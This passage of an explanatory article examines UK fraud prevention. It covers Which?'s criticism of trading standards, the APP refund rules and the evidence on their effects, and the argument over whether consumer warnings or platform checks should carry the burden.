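Which? also criticises how little anyone checks the results. Most of the money comes from central government, but councils decide how to spend it, and no national body collects regular figures on what each service does. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, raised similar concerns in 2016. National Trading Standards (NTS) has no statutory basis and relies on individual councils to take legal action. Which? wants national teams with their own legal powers, larger regional services and compulsory reporting.

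Barnet Council replied publicly after a resident complained to Which? that its officers "weren't interested" when rogue builders intimidated him. According to Which?'s *Government must act to tackle criminals taking over high streets*, the council said it had since brought its service back in-house and expanded it to eight officers, or one for every 50,000 people. From April 2025 the team had carried out 51 inspections, seized illegal goods worth about £121,000 and prosecuted one rogue trader. This suggests a real improvement, but the seizures came from local shops and would do little to deter an online seller. Which?'s press release includes no reply from the government.

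### Who should carry the burden

There is a good argument that public warnings shift the work of stopping fraud onto consumers. A warning about fake adverts relies on millions of people checking every advert they see, when the platform could check each advertiser once. The platform also earns money from the advert, while the victim and the banks bear the loss. Warnings can also make victims feel foolish, even though experiments show that careful people often miss a convincing fake.

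Banks have made a similar case against technology companies. In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP fraud cases began online and 16% began through phone networks, and each group accounted for a third of losses. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute to the cost of preventing fraud, and wants online marketplaces to verify sellers and provide secure payment. Banks have a financial interest in sharing these costs, but the consumer group Which? raised similar concerns in a joint letter with UK Finance to the government.

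For bank transfers, a bank can legally count an ignored warning against a customer only if the warning was specific to the payment and clearly assessed how likely it was to be a scam. A general warning does not meet this test, so someone who had read the NTS watchlist and still paid a fake shop by bank transfer would not lose their refund for that reason.

The refund rules offer some evidence that companies do more to prevent fraud when it costs them money. Frontier Economics estimated that the rules had reduced APP losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams a year. The banks that had the most fraud beforehand improved the most. UK Finance objects that the review will have missed many romance and investment scams, because it counted frauds by the date of payment and victims can take months or years to realise they have been defrauded. That criticism is fair, and UK Finance's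 figures show that APP losses rose in 2025, though they could still be lower than they would have been without the rules.

The PSR sees no sign that refunds have made customers reckless, which some people had also predicted. It bases this on banks still rejecting very few claims for carelessness. This is weak evidence because it measures banks' decisions rather than customers' behaviour, but nobody seems to have found evidence that customers have become more reckless.

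The best argument for warnings is that they are quick and cheap to issue. NTS could warn about copycat sites in ChatGPT's answers within months of Russell & Bromley's collapse, whereas the Online Safety Act's duties on paid adverts may still not be in force by mid-2027, more than three and a half years after the Act became law. Warnings can also cover scams that the advertising code will never cover, such as a phone call that uses a clone of a daughter's voice.

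Warnings are worth issuing but are not enough on their own. A parent who gets a call from a cloned voice may be the only person able to stop the fraud, so it makes sense to tell parents to ring back. Platform checks on paid adverts would protect people who never read a warning, including many of those most likely to lose money. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish a report in December 2026 on which platforms fraudsters used most in 2024 and 2025, which should show where checks are most needed.
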